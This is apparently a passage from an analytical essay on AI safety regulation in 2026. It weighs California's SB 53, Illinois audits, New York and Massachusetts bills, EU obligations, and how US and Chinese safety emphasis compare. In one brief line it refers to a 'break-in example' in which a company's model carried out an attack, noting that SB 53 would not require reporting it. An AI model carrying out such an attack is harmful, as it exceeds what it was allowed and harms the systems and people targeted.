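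California also has commercial leverage, because AI companies have too much invested there to leave easily. AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. But the same money helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives its politicians a reason to be lenient, although the attorney general still sued OpenAI.

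A weakness of the argument from law is that a law can bind a company without requiring much of it. In the break-in example, SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state about its model's attack.

A more sceptical view is that the state laws survived but mostly require disclosure. Even the Illinois audits will only check whether companies keep their own promises. CSIS sees a "lock-in effect" after SB 53 passed, as New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill moved towards the same text.

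The sceptics are largely right about the states but less so about the EU, where developers must reduce risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can recall a model. The word "survived" also wrongly implies that stronger rules were in force before 2025. Biden's order required only reports, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Trump won the election, so Trump's change of policy can't explain why the rules are mild.

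The three views differ little on the facts, but they define a government's emphasis on safety differently. Someone who means diplomacy will look at summits and treaties, where Washington matters most and has said the least about safety. Someone who means law will look at what developers must do or pay for, and will find more such requirements in 2026 than in 2024. The sceptics look at whether a rule makes a company test more carefully or hold back a dangerous model, and the evidence on that is still poor.

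The same meaning has to apply to China, whichever one is chosen. It is fair to compare Xi's speech in Shanghai with Vance's in Paris, because both are diplomacy. Concluding that Chinese models are now safer than American ones would require evidence from inside the companies, which neither speech provides.
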